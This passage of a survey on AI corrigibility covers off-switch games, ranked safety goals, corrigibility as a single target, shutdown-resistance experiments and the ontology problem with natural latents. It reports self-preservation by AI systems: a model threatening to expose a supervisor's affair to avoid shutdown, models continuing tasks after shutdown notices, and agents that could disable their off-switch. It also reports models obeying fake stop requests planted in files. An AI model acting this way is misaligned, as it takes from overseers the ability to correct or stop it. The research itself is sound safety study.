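Thornley tries to keep the off-switch working by designing agents that don't care when they shut down. Another approach is to give the agent a reason to want a working off-switch. MIRI's designs treated the agent's utility function as settled and tried to make the agent shut down when someone pressed the button. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead describes a robot that wants whatever its user wants but isn't sure what that is. If a person reaches for the switch, the robot has evidence that it was about to make a mistake.

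### Deferring because the person may know better

The robot has an action in mind and can do three things. It can act at once, which bypasses the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to allow it. Let $U$ be what the action is worth to the person. The robot has only a probability distribution over $U$, while the person knows whether $U$ is positive and allows the action only if it is. Waiting is then never worse than deciding alone:

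$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

Suppose the action is worth either 10 or −10. The robot's expected results depend on how sure it is that the action is good, and on how often the person decides wrongly:

| Robot's confidence | Act at once | Wait for a person who never errs | Wait for a person who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
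| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

If the person never errs, the robot gains less from deferring as it becomes more certain that it is right, and gains nothing at 100% certainty. If the person gets one decision in ten wrong, the robot stops deferring once it is more than 90% sure, because it then thinks it is less likely to be wrong than the person is.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a more general result for a robot whose beliefs about $U$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Its incentive to wait is

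$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the person allows the action, $\pi'$ is how fast that probability rises as the action gets better, and $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the person overruled it at random. The first is what the person's judgement adds, and it vanishes if the robot has no uncertainty or the person's choices have nothing to do with $U$. That is sometimes the right answer. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off-switch.

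This improves on utility indifference, because an uncertain robot strictly prefers to leave the switch working and has no reason to press it itself. But the incentive comes from uncertainty, and a more capable agent will usually be less uncertain. People lose little if the agent's confidence is justified, but the off-switch is meant for cases where it isn't. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override, Ryan Carey showed that an agent that starts with wrong beliefs about people's values or rationality can resist correction even within this framework.

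Designers can't simply make the robot less sure of itself, because too much uncertainty makes it less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that in their game the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself.

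### When each side sees only part of the situation

In the original game, the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption but keeps the person perfectly rational. In its main example, an AI has code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs operating system version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the AI knows whether the code is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

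| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the user has to decide without knowing whether the code is legacy or modern. Running the code averages −1 on version 1.0 and 2 on version 2.0, so the user agrees only on version 2.0, and the overall average is 1. The AI and user do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking, which averages 1, and asks only about modern code. The user can then infer from being asked that the code is modern, refuse on version 1.0 and gain 5 on version 2.0, for an average of 2.5. This raises the overall average to 1.75, the highest possible. So under the best policy the AI acts without the user's approval half the time, even though it shares the user's goals and the user makes no mistakes.

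Garber and colleagues prove that an AI can always defer without loss to someone who knows everything it knows, and that it never needs to defer to someone who knows nothing it doesn't. Between these extremes, giving the user more information can make the AI defer less. In a variant with software versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the AI always asks if the user knows only the first digit. If the user knows the full version number, the AI runs one of the two kinds of code without asking. In other games, giving the AI one more possible message changes its best policy from always asking to hardly ever asking. Deference becomes optimal again if the AI can report everything it has observed, but people must then be able to understand the report.

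In all these games, the AI defers only when it estimates that deferring has the best expected outcome. MIRI wanted an agent that people could correct even when that estimate was wrong.

### Five goals in order of importance

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes deference a goal in its own right and ranks it above the task. The agent maximises a weighted sum of its scores on five goals. The weights below are one choice that works if the task score is between −1 and 1.

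| Goal | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for proposing an action and waiting, −1 for acting alone or switching itself off | 0.7 |
| Access to the switch | 0 if the expected chance that the button works stays the same, otherwise down to −1 | 0.5 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, otherwise −1 | 0.4 |
| Low impact | 0 if a set of other possible goals stays as achievable as before, otherwise down to −1 | 0.3 |
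| Task | Between −1 and 1 | 0.1 |

In a weighted sum, enough gains on the lower goals could outweigh a loss on a higher one. Nayebi excludes this with three conditions:

$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5,\qquad \alpha_3 > \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5,\qquad \alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\,\alpha_5$$

The $\alpha$s are the weights in order, $B$ is the most the task can gain or lose, and $|c_{\min}|$ is the smallest penalty the agent can incur for a side effect. With $B = 1$ and $c_{\min} = -1$, which makes the penalty all or nothing, the conditions require 0.7 > 0.65, 0.4 > 0.25 and 0.3 > 0.2, so these weights meet them. Finer penalties make the conditions harder to meet. If penalties came in steps of 0.1, the low-impact weight would have to be more than 20 times the task weight.

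Suppose the agent considers disabling the switch and acting. Its deference score would fall from +1 to −1, which lowers its total score by 1.4, and it would gain at most 0.2 on the task. Even if waiting somehow involved a lie and a side effect that acting avoided, the total gain from acting would be 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.3, so the agent would still wait.

Nayebi proves that in a single round, the best policy always proposes its action and waits, leaves the switch working, makes only true statements, avoids side effects, and pursues the task within those limits. The result holds however confident the agent is and whatever each side knows, so it avoids both weaknesses of the off-switch games. Soares and colleagues left open how much work an agent should give up to stay correctable. Nayebi settles the question with an agent that would give up all of it.

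The agent has to ask before every action, though, and the person still has to judge well. In Nayebi's example, the action is worth −2, shutting down is worth −1 and the person always agrees to the action, so a perfectly corrigible agent does harm. To prove that the agent is beneficial on average, Nayebi assumes a vigilant person who switches it off whenever shutdown looks better on the available evidence.

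### More than one step

Nayebi's second main theorem covers an agent that acts repeatedly and values a reward $t$ steps away at $\gamma^t$ times an immediate one. Breaking a rule now might bring such an agent more reward later, so the proof requires each safety margin to exceed the most the agent could gain over all later steps. In the example, waiting beats acting alone by at least 1.4 − 1.3 = 0.1, while the agent could gain up to $4\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ later. So $\gamma$ has to be below about 0.024, which means the agent must value a reward one step away at less than 2.5% of an immediate one.

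Other weights help only a little. Nayebi's appendix gives 1/3 as the limit when $c_{\min} = -1$, but this comes from adjusting the weights separately. The margins and the ranking together require the second, third and fourth weights each to exceed the possible later gain, and the first to exceed twice that gain. With $B = 1$, the weights add up to more than five times the later gain. The later gain is $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the sum of the weights, so $\gamma$ must be below 1/11. Reinforcement learning commonly uses values such as 0.99. Nayebi suggests clipping rewards when $\gamma$ is larger, but does not work out how clipping affects the margins, which depend on the same rewards.

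Corrigibility may require short-sightedness for reasons beyond the details of this proof, since a different construction also relies on it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) turns nearly any goal into one that leads the AI to accept updates. The AI predicts the reward it would get if it could prevent updates without penalty, then pursues that predicted reward without looking further ahead. Hudson reports corrigible behaviour in small grid worlds and in language models given the goal through a prompt, and argues that the method does not reduce performance.

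MIRI's fourth condition, that the agent's successors must obey too, holds in Nayebi's framework by stipulation. The agent creates other agents through a special "spawn" action, which copies the five goals into them. In MIRI's building-site example, the agent could write the machinery's software as ordinary code instead of using that action. The remaining safeguard is that somebody has to approve the code first, but that person may not notice that it ignores the shutdown button.

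Nayebi also considers what happens if an attacker overwrites the goals. No program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules. One can build an agent that runs some other program and breaks the rules only if that program finishes. A perfect checker could therefore tell whether any program ever finishes, which Alan Turing showed to be impossible. Like Moser and colleagues' result about automated gates, this is a worst-case result that no longer holds under a fixed time limit. Checking an agent for a set number of steps is feasible, but it gives no assurance about later steps.

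### What the theorems take for granted

The second goal depends on a function that gives 1 for states of the world in which the button works and 0 for the rest. Nayebi defines the button as working if pressing it leads to a state that counts as "off". Designers can list the "off" states in a game that has only a few states, but somebody has to find them in a real AI's model of the world. It isn't obvious whether an AI is off if it has stopped running but a copy continues elsewhere, or if a program it wrote last week is still trading shares. MIRI's diamond example raises the same difficulty for "atom".

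To score truthfulness, Nayebi assigns every message a set of situations in which it is true. This works for a small formal language, but ordinary language would require a correct translation from sentences into the AI's own concepts. Nayebi proposes to approximate the score with factual-accuracy checks such as TruthfulQA, a set of questions on which models tend to repeat common human errors. Those checks work where people already know the answer. But the statements that matter most for an off-switch are about what the AI's proposed action would do, and people may have no independent way to check them. Nayebi acknowledges that true statements can also leave out something crucial.

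The agent must also have learned all five goals accurately. With the weights above, the probability of failure in a single round is at most about 23 times the total error. Even if the agent planned perfectly, guaranteeing a failure rate below 1% would require the learned utility to be within about 0.0001 of the true one, on a scale from −2 to 1.2. The requirement is much stricter over several steps. With $\gamma = 0.02$, the five-step guarantee doesn't usefully limit the probability of failure unless the total error is below roughly 1.4 billionths.

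Nayebi's abstract describes these errors as mean-squared, a kind of average, but the proof requires them to be small in every possible history. The difference matters for MIRI's worry about generalisation because an AI could have a tiny average error on its training data and a large error in situations that arise only once it is much more capable. The sharp left turn is a prediction that this will happen.

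Nayebi thinks the remaining work is ordinary machine learning: collecting data that covers enough situations, testing the system for weaknesses and adjusting the weights. The reasoning is that once the five signals are reliable, the agent has no hidden incentive to work around them, so any failure comes from a measurement that people can improve. Nayebi has shown that the conditions are compatible in a simple setting, which nobody had done in 2015, and has said exactly what designers would need to measure. But the remaining work includes learning what "off" and "true" mean in an AI's own model, accurately enough to hold in unfamiliar situations. That is a large part of what MIRI meant by ontology identification and value specification, and it doesn't become easier by being called ordinary machine learning.

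Nayebi's multi-step theorem also doesn't cover an agent that can replace all its future rewards with a larger constant. Nayebi uses such an agent to prove that ordinary reward maximisers can't be corrigible in general. The five-goal agent also maximises a sum of rewards, but the theorem assumes that these rewards stay within their original limits.

### Making correction the only goal

Nayebi ranks the task last. Max Harms (2024), in *0. CAST*, argues for removing the task from the agent's basic goals. Under CAST, short for "Corrigibility as Singular Target", the agent would want only to be correctable, and would do other work because the people in charge ask for it. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, describe this goal as empowering designated people to guide, correct and control the AI.

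An agent that wants to cure cancer as well as be corrigible has a reason to stop people from changing its mind about cancer. If it wants only to be corrigible, it has no such reason, and an almost corrigible agent might even help people fix its remaining faults. Harms therefore hoped that small errors would shrink over time, and called this an attractor basin. Harms also regards obedience, transparency, caution and willingness to shut down as results of one fairly simple property, which an AI could learn more easily than all of human values. If that is right, the conflict MIRI found between keeping machines obedient and maximising $U_N$ disappears, because the agent has no separate $U_N$ to maximise.

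Harms has since withdrawn part of the case. The proposal included a mathematical measure of how much power people have over the outcome, which a later note in *0. CAST* says "failed catastrophically". The measure took how good the outcome is by some set of values when a person's action expresses those values, and subtracted a baseline in which the action expresses different ones. An agent can raise the result by making the baseline worse. Because the baseline consists of cases in which people act on the values they really have, as they nearly always do, an agent maximising the measure would ruin the actual world while serving people in hypothetical cases.

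Harms also came to doubt the picture of a basin. Two minds can be almost equally corrigible yet work very differently, so the last improvement might require building a new system from scratch. Testing could also stop being informative. A mechanic can change parts until an engine stops grinding, then drive the car to check whether the fault is gone. With a very powerful AI, that last step might be irreversible. Without a much better theory of minds, Harms expects developers to stop finding flaws long before they have fixed them all. Harms still considers corrigibility the most promising target for anyone who insists on building such a system.

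Paul Christiano has argued that training which rewards deference would make corrigibility stable, while Harms doubts that corrigibility would emerge from training an AI to satisfy people's preferences. *The Veto Variable* notes that no result settles whether the basin exists. CAST was also untested when Harms discussed it in an interview with Robert Wiblin in October 2025, with essentially no benchmarks, training runs or experimental papers.

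Harms, who proposed CAST, has been a researcher at MIRI since 2017, according to MIRI's staff page *Max Harms*, but presents the proposal as independent work that colleagues may not endorse. Jeremy Gillen, a critic of CAST who used to work at MIRI, doubted in *AI Corrigibility Debate* (2025) that attempting it would make an early superintelligence behave any better. So people from the institute that posed the problem disagree about whether corrigibility is a simple target, and Harms's hopes for it are not evidence that outsiders have solved it.

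### What shutdown tests measure

Researchers can also ask current AI systems to stop and see what they do. The best-known experiments found resistance. In one, Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair. Thorstad examines a larger study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who gave thirteen models a list of mathematics problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut it down. They counted the model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

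The instructions conflicted, since the models also had a task to finish. Telling them to comply with shutdown reduced resistance to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Adding that they should comply even if this interrupted the task reduced Grok 4's resistance to 67%, and giving the instruction priority over everything else reduced it to 2%. DeepMind's interpretability team then found that resistance disappeared in three models when it explained that they could allow the shutdown by going on to request the next problem. Resistance also disappeared when the team told the models they were being shut down so that a more capable system could replace them. That reason would be unlikely to reassure an agent determined to survive, so confusion about conflicting orders seems a better explanation for most of these results.

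Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, tried to remove some of this ambiguity in *ShutdownMod* (October 2026). They took recordings of AI agents working on programming tasks, cut each one off at some point, inserted a request to stop and asked a model to continue from there. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature to confirm that its authorised operator sent the request. The 63,000 tests covered every combination of seven models, 150 tasks or recorded sessions, six kinds of request and ten cut-off points.

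The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified (repairs to existing software), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and 1.4% on SWE-chat (real developers' sessions). The Terminal-Bench results show how much depended on the signature check. In a further test without the check, Biyani and colleagues hid 32 fake stop requests in the files and query results that each model read, and a model that stopped in response to one was making a mistake.

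| Model | Did not stop, check available | Did not stop, no check | Obeyed a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 always stopped on these tasks when it could verify the request, but carried on nearly a quarter of the time when it couldn't. Some apparent resistance is therefore reasonable suspicion, because a model that stops for anyone is easy to sabotage. But suspicion doesn't explain all of it, since about 61% of the failures on SWE-chat came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Kimi, for example, verified one request and then postponed the shutdown because its finished work was "unsubmitted".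 In most failures on the two benchmarks, the model was less explicit and just issued its next command.

These numbers can help people decide whether to deploy one of these models and help developers compare remedies, but they cover only a small part of corrigibility. *ShutdownMod* tests whether a model stops when asked, the first of the five conditions that Soares and colleagues set. The mathematics experiment also gave models a chance to avoid a shutdown they knew was coming. Neither tested whether a model would influence whether people ask it to stop, or build something that keeps running after it has stopped.

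Inferring how a stronger agent would behave is harder still. Thorstad argues that resistance during a mathematics exercise is little evidence of what future systems would do when their actions threatened a catastrophe, and that the low rates in most models might even count against widespread resistance. Good results call for the same caution, because a model might stop because it has learned to obey, has no plans that a shutdown would spoil, or recognises a test, and all three would produce the same score today. Biyani and colleagues made some progress on test recognition, since outside judges were significantly less likely to recognise the tests based on real developers' sessions as tests. It is harder to rule out that a model stops because it has no plans to protect, since a model halfway through a software repair has little to lose by stopping. Thornley's theorems concern agents that prefer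 what would happen if nobody pressed the button, and such an agent has more reason to resist the more it could achieve by staying on.

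## Does a theory of shared concepts solve the ontology problem?

Nayebi's ranked goals need a function that picks out the states in which an AI counts as "off", and MIRI's diamond example needs one that picks out atoms. In both cases people have to find their own concept in a world model they did not write. John Wentworth and David Lorell have a theorem about when a concept in one mind's model must also be present in another's. Sam Eisenstat has a related theory, and Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel have tried to state goals in terms that keep their meaning however the model changes.

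### When a goal outlives its model

De Blanc (2011) described the general problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, when MIRI was still called the Singularity Institute. Here, an ontology is the set of objects and states that a model of the world contains. Programmers state an agent's goal in terms of its first ontology, which is the one they understand. If the agent later adopts a better model, the goal may refer to things the new model lacks, and the agent has to resolve this "ontological crisis" before it can plan. For example, an agent with the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature might understand that goal in terms of how atoms move, and then adopt a quantum model with no atoms in it.

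De Blanc's remedy was to translate the goal. For each state $s$ of the new model, a translation $\varphi$ gives the probability that $s$ corresponds to each old state $t$. The agent then scores new states by the old utility function $U_0$:

$$U_1(s)=\sum_t \varphi(t\mid s)\,U_0(t)$$

A computer search picks $\varphi$ and a translation in the other direction so that each model reproduces the other's predictions as closely as possible.

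Suppose an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best translation between the two models matches the left end with the left end and the right with the right, and splits the middle square of the five about evenly between the two inner squares of the four, so the agent still goes to the right-hand end.

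This goal was easy to preserve because the agent can see the end of the corridor. If its goal had been the third of the four squares, the same translation would give the fourth of the five squares a value of 1 and the middle square a value of about 0.5. The match between the models doesn't show whether the designers would have wanted those values. De Blanc called the method ad hoc. It covers only models with a finite list of states, assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same, and takes too much computation for large models.

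### What MIRI wanted from a solution

The diamond maximiser became the standard test case. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* asks for a program that would make about as much diamond as is physically possible, given a computer larger than physics allows. It defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and a carbon atom as any nucleus with six protons, together with its electrons. The agent's score is the total time carbon atoms spend bonded this way. The precise goal avoids the difficulty of describing human values, and the unlimited computing power avoids the need for efficiency. A simpler version also leaves out self-modification and other agents, so little remains except the ontology problem.

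Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* shows how the obvious attempt to design an agent that makes diamond fails. AIXI, the idealised agent that considers every computable environment, treats its hypotheses as black boxes that predict its sensor readings. Some of them presumably represent diamonds, but there is no general rule for finding where. Suppose the designers instead allow only hypotheses that describe a universe of classical atoms, and write a function that counts carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours. The agent then sees the results of quantum experiments. Since it can't consider a quantum universe, its simplest explanation is a huge computer, made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls its webcam. It will try to make diamond in the imagined universe outside that computer, and nobody knows what behaviour this would produce.

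A solution would have to do several things, still with unlimited computing power:

- identify carbon without assuming that today's physics is final;
- find carbon in whatever form the agent's model happens to represent it;
- attach the goal to the right things again each time the model changes, which Arbital calls "utility rebinding";
- notice borderline cases and, ideally, ask the programmers about them;
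- give the agent no motive to influence what counts as diamond;
- make the agent act on the result.

Arbital offers no candidate formula for utility rebinding, and this gap is the original obstacle. The problem could arise well before an AI discovered new physics, if the AI found a more efficient way to represent diamonds. Asking the programmers doesn't avoid it, since the AI also has to find the programmers in its new model. But Arbital lists this among the problems more likely to be averted in practice, for instance because programmers might keep up with changes in the AI's representations.

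A reader of the article raised a stronger objection: the problem is an artefact of the diamond example, which tempts people to write a goal by hand in the AI's own ontology. The reader said everyone agrees that this won't work. If an AI learned what "programmer" means from experience, the same learning should also let it work out what the word means under new physics. The reader accepted that getting an agent to care about things in the outside world is a real problem, but thought this was a strange way to attack it. If the objection is right, an AI that learns its concepts may never need a formula for rebinding. People would still need assurance that its concept of a programmer had stayed the same as theirs.

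### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when such an assurance is possible. A latent variable, such as the temperature of a gas, isn't observed directly, but a model uses it to explain what is observed. Alice and Bob each have a model of the same two observables, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and may explain them with different latents. Alice wants to know when Bob's latent is guaranteed to contain hers.

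Her latent $\Lambda$ is "natural" if it meets two conditions. The first is mediation, which means that the two observables are independent once $\Lambda$ is known:

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)$$

The second is redundancy, which means that each observable alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$:

$$\Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$$

Temperature approximately meets both conditions for two well-separated chunks of gas in a sealed box that has had time to settle. Anyone who measures either chunk can work out the temperature very precisely. Someone who already knows the temperature learns almost nothing about the molecules in one chunk from studying those in the other.

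If Alice's latent $\Lambda_A$ is natural and Bob's latent $\Lambda_B$ satisfies mediation, then $\Lambda_A$ is a function of $\Lambda_B$. The reason is that each observable reveals Alice's latent, so it is part of what the two have in common, and everything they have in common goes through Bob's latent. In symbols, let $H$ be the uncertainty that remains about a variable and $I$ the information that two variables share:

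$$H(\Lambda_A\mid\Lambda_B)=I\big(f_1(X_1);f_2(X_2)\mid\Lambda_B\big)\le I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda_B)=0$$

Within this set-up, natural latents are also the only ones with a guaranteed translation. Bob could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as his latent, because each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's latent is therefore sure to be a function of Bob's only if it is a function of each observable, which is the redundancy condition. If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other.

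Real concepts seldom meet the conditions exactly, so the approximate version matters more. Suppose that Bob's latent leaves at most $\varepsilon_{\text{med}}$ bits of shared information unexplained, and that either observable leaves at most $\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent. A bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. Then

$$H(\Lambda_A\mid\Lambda_B)\le\varepsilon_{\text{med}}+2\,\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$$

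Small errors in the conditions therefore produce only a small error in the translation.

The new theorem is an advance on Wentworth's earlier work because it needs only two variables and gives an explicit error bound. Critics had pointed out that an earlier theorem applied only to infinitely many variables, so it did not cover objects that exist in finite numbers, such as windows. Wentworth conceded that extending it had been harder than expected.

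### Two batches of coin flips

Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, and every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Someone flips it in two batches of 1,000. Bob thinks about the coin's bias, while Alice thinks only about which side came up more often in the first batch.

Bob's latent satisfies mediation exactly, because the batches are independent once the bias is known. Alice's latent is nearly redundant, because the second batch nearly always has the same majority as the first. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that someone who sees only the second batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. Bob's mediation error is 0, so by the theorem his latent determines Alice's to within $2\times0.058\approx0.12$ bits. Calculating the uncertainty directly gives about 0.04 bits, which is well within the bound.

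Translation in the other direction fails. If Bob learns only that heads came up more often, the bias could still be almost anything above a half. Alice's latent isn't natural, because it doesn't explain most of what the two batches share, which is about 3.9 bits. A finer summary of the coin explains more, but one batch is then a less reliable guide to it:

| Summary of the coin | Shared information left unexplained | Uncertainty after seeing one batch |
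|---|---|---|
| Majority in the first batch | About 2.9 bits | About 0.06 bits, from the second batch |
| Bias, in ten equal bands | About 1 bit | About 0.3 bits |
| Bias, in a hundred equal bands | Almost none | About 2.3 bits |

Two observables have an exact natural latent only when each one alone determines the same quantity with certainty and the two are independent given that quantity. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that many systems have no natural latent, even approximately. So their theorem doesn't show that human concepts in general will translate between ontologies, and someone has to check the conditions for each concept.

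### Where the obstacle went

Carbon is plausibly a natural latent. A sample's chemical reactions and the light it gives off when heated each reveal which element it is, and knowing the element explains most of the connection between the two. If carbon is a natural latent over those observations, any later physics that makes the same predictions about them, and explains the connection, must contain enough information to tell carbon from everything else. This holds whether the new theory's basic objects are atoms, fields or something nobody has thought of. For concepts like this, the theorem answers one of MIRI's worries, that a better model might contain nothing for the old goal to refer to.

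The answer depends on the premise that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the same observables, and agree on how to divide them into $X_1$ and $X_2$. The approximate version relaxes mediation and redundancy but keeps this premise. People usually adopt a new theory when its predictions differ from the old one's, but the premise only requires agreement about the observables in question. General relativity and Newton's theory make nearly the same predictions about a falling apple, so a concept that is natural over such ordinary observations should survive the change from one theory to the other. The premise is therefore reasonable for much of everyday physics and chemistry. It is least reasonable where an AI can predict something much better than people can, which is also where people would most want to understand its reasoning.

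The theorem leaves out more of the ontology problem by assuming that both agents have the same observables. In the gas example, the observables are the detailed states of the molecules in each chunk, so both agents already describe the world in terms of molecules. In the diamond problem, this low-level description changes. The agents could instead use sensor readings, which keep their meaning through any change in physical theory, but then the theorem covers only concepts that the readings reveal. Suppose two cameras point at a diamond, and an AI can feed both of them a fake picture. Each feed shows that a diamond appears to be there, but not whether it is, so the guarantee applies only to the appearance of a diamond. A separate line of research, called eliciting latent knowledge, studies how to find out what an AI knows beyond what the cameras show.

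The choice of observables also determines which of several similar concepts results. Carbon-14 reacts almost exactly like ordinary carbon-12, but is heavier and decays. Chemical observations lead to a concept that covers both, while two measurements of mass lead to one that separates them. Both concepts may be natural, and the mathematics can't show which one the designers care about. Arbital compares this with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Once people know that minds have parts, they have to decide how much to value a creature that has only some of them, and if they redefine "person" in terms of those parts, they make that decision implicitly.

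Finally, the theorem shows that a translation exists but not how to find it. Bob's latent could be the entire state of a neural network, and the function that extracts Alice's concept from it could be extremely complicated. If Bob kept his notes in cipher with the key attached, they would still determine Alice's concept, and the theorem would still hold. MIRI worried both that the concept might be missing from the new model and that nobody would know where to look for it. Wentworth and Lorell have made progress on the first worry, under a substantial assumption, but the second remains.

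### Do trained networks share concepts?

Wentworth and Lorell think that shared concepts largely arise by default. Babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must already have picked out most of the things it might refer to. Researchers find human-interpretable features inside neural networks. Engineers can merge parts of different networks and get something that works, and a 2024 study by Minyoung Huh and colleagues suggests that different networks largely converge on common internal representations.

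This is evidence against the view that every mind divides the world into concepts in its own arbitrary way. It is weaker evidence for natural latents, because two networks can have similar representations without either of them satisfying mediation or redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell measure neither condition in a trained network, and their only worked calculation is about coins. The networks also learned from similar data, much of it made by people, so we may be able to infer little from their agreement about an AI that later develops concepts of its own.

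A direct test has taken longer than Wentworth hoped. *The Plan* (Wentworth 2021) aimed for a "thermometer" for abstraction, a tool that would measure which concepts a system uses and present them in a standard form. Wentworth thought understanding abstraction was the best place to start because so many other problems depended on it, including how to recognise an agent inside a network. Wentworth expected, or at least hoped, to have efficient algorithms to demonstrate in the first half of 2022.

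In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth reports partial progress on the physical question of which features of a system make one summary of it better than others. Natural latents indicate what information a summary has to carry, but they give much less guidance on the form in which a mind will store it, or on the laws that connect one high-level variable with another. Wentworth calls the question of how networks represent the structure of the world "wide open". One way to study it, which the update presents as future work, is to train several kinds of network on images or video of physical systems, find out how each represents them, and look for what the representations have in common.

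### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable, but people's concepts are interconnected. Understanding fluid mechanics involves knowing differential equations, which also help with population dynamics. Eisenstat's theory of condensation is an attempt to explain how concepts are organised in this way. Abram Demski introduces it in *Condensation* (2025) by imagining an information desk.

The clerks at the desk keep notebooks, each with a tag for every question it helps to answer. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk has to fetch every notebook that has any of the relevant tags. The aim is to minimise the amount of text the clerk fetches. Suppose that fluid mechanics takes 60 pages, population dynamics 40, and the differential equations behind both another 30:

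| Arrangement | Pages fetched for fluids only | Pages fetched for populations only | Pages fetched for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One notebook for everything | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| Two notebooks, each with the equations | 90 | 70 | 160 |
| Three notebooks, one for the equations | 90 | 70 | 130 |

The third arrangement is at least as good as the others whatever the visitor asks. Ordinary data compression minimises only total length, so it wouldn't distinguish one notebook from three. Condensation favours storing the shared idea separately.

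In the mathematical version, the notebooks are latent variables and the answers are given variables. A condensation is perfect if, for every set of questions, the clerk fetches only as much information as the answers contain. Eisenstat proved that two nearly perfect condensations of the same given variables must approximately correspond. This extends the natural latents result, which is the special case with one shared notebook and a separate notebook for the details of each observable. The theory can also describe a mind that learns new concepts it can't define in terms of its old ones.

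Some data have no nearly perfect condensation. An example is the results of two fair coin tosses, together with a third fact, whether the coins match. Any two of these facts are independent, so no notebook can usefully serve two of them, and each fact needs one bit of its own. A visitor who asks for all three gets three bits, although two would be enough because any two facts imply the third. *Condensation* lists other limits. The theory ignores how much computation is needed, and its results depend on visitors asking several questions at once and clerks fetching every notebook with a matching tag, which is hard to justify as a description of thinking.

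The correspondence also requires both minds to organise answers to the same questions. This is the natural latents premise in another form, and it is hard to meet if questions people have never asked matter to the AI. Demski suggests applying the theory to a network's internal activity to extract features people can interpret, or building networks that organise their knowledge this way from the start. Either would be a step towards locating concepts, a problem Wentworth and Lorell's theorem leaves open, but neither is yet a method that works on a real AI.

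### Goals about computations

One can try to state the goal in terms that mean the same in every model, instead of matching an old concept to a new model. Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* uses hypotheses that cover both the results of computations and the state of the physical world. Each hypothesis can have its own kind of physical state, so one might describe atoms and another quantum fields. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform then determines, roughly, which computations the universe is running.

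A goal stated in terms of which computations run makes sense under all these hypotheses, and a change of physics doesn't affect what it refers to. The approach also helps the agent locate itself in the universe. The atomic version of AIXI needed a hand-written rule to tell the agent which part of a simulated universe was its webcam. In Kosoy and Appel's theory, the agent is itself a computation, so it can locate itself by finding where the universe runs it. The theory needs infra-Bayesianism because, under ordinary probability, the bridge transform wrongly implies that almost every program is always running.

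This comes closer than natural latents to removing the crisis, because it needs no translation between kinds of physics. It does so by requiring goals to be about computations. Diamond is a material, not a computation, so the agent MIRI asked for would need some further way to express its goal. A goal about people fits better if a person is a kind of computation, but then somebody has to identify another concept by specifying which computations are people.

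The form of the goals is also a problem, because an agent in this framework can't prefer that fewer computations run. It therefore can't regard a mind in agony as worse than no mind at all. Kosoy considers this conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory, and has said that every known way around it requires accepting something philosophically strange.

### Would the concepts survive a more capable agent?

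Soares credited Wentworth with attacking the real problem, but thought the guess behind the programme was probably wrong, at least about reading an alien mind's concepts. If a mind's concepts depend heavily on its design, training and goals, a theory of useful concepts won't be enough to predict which ones a particular AI uses.

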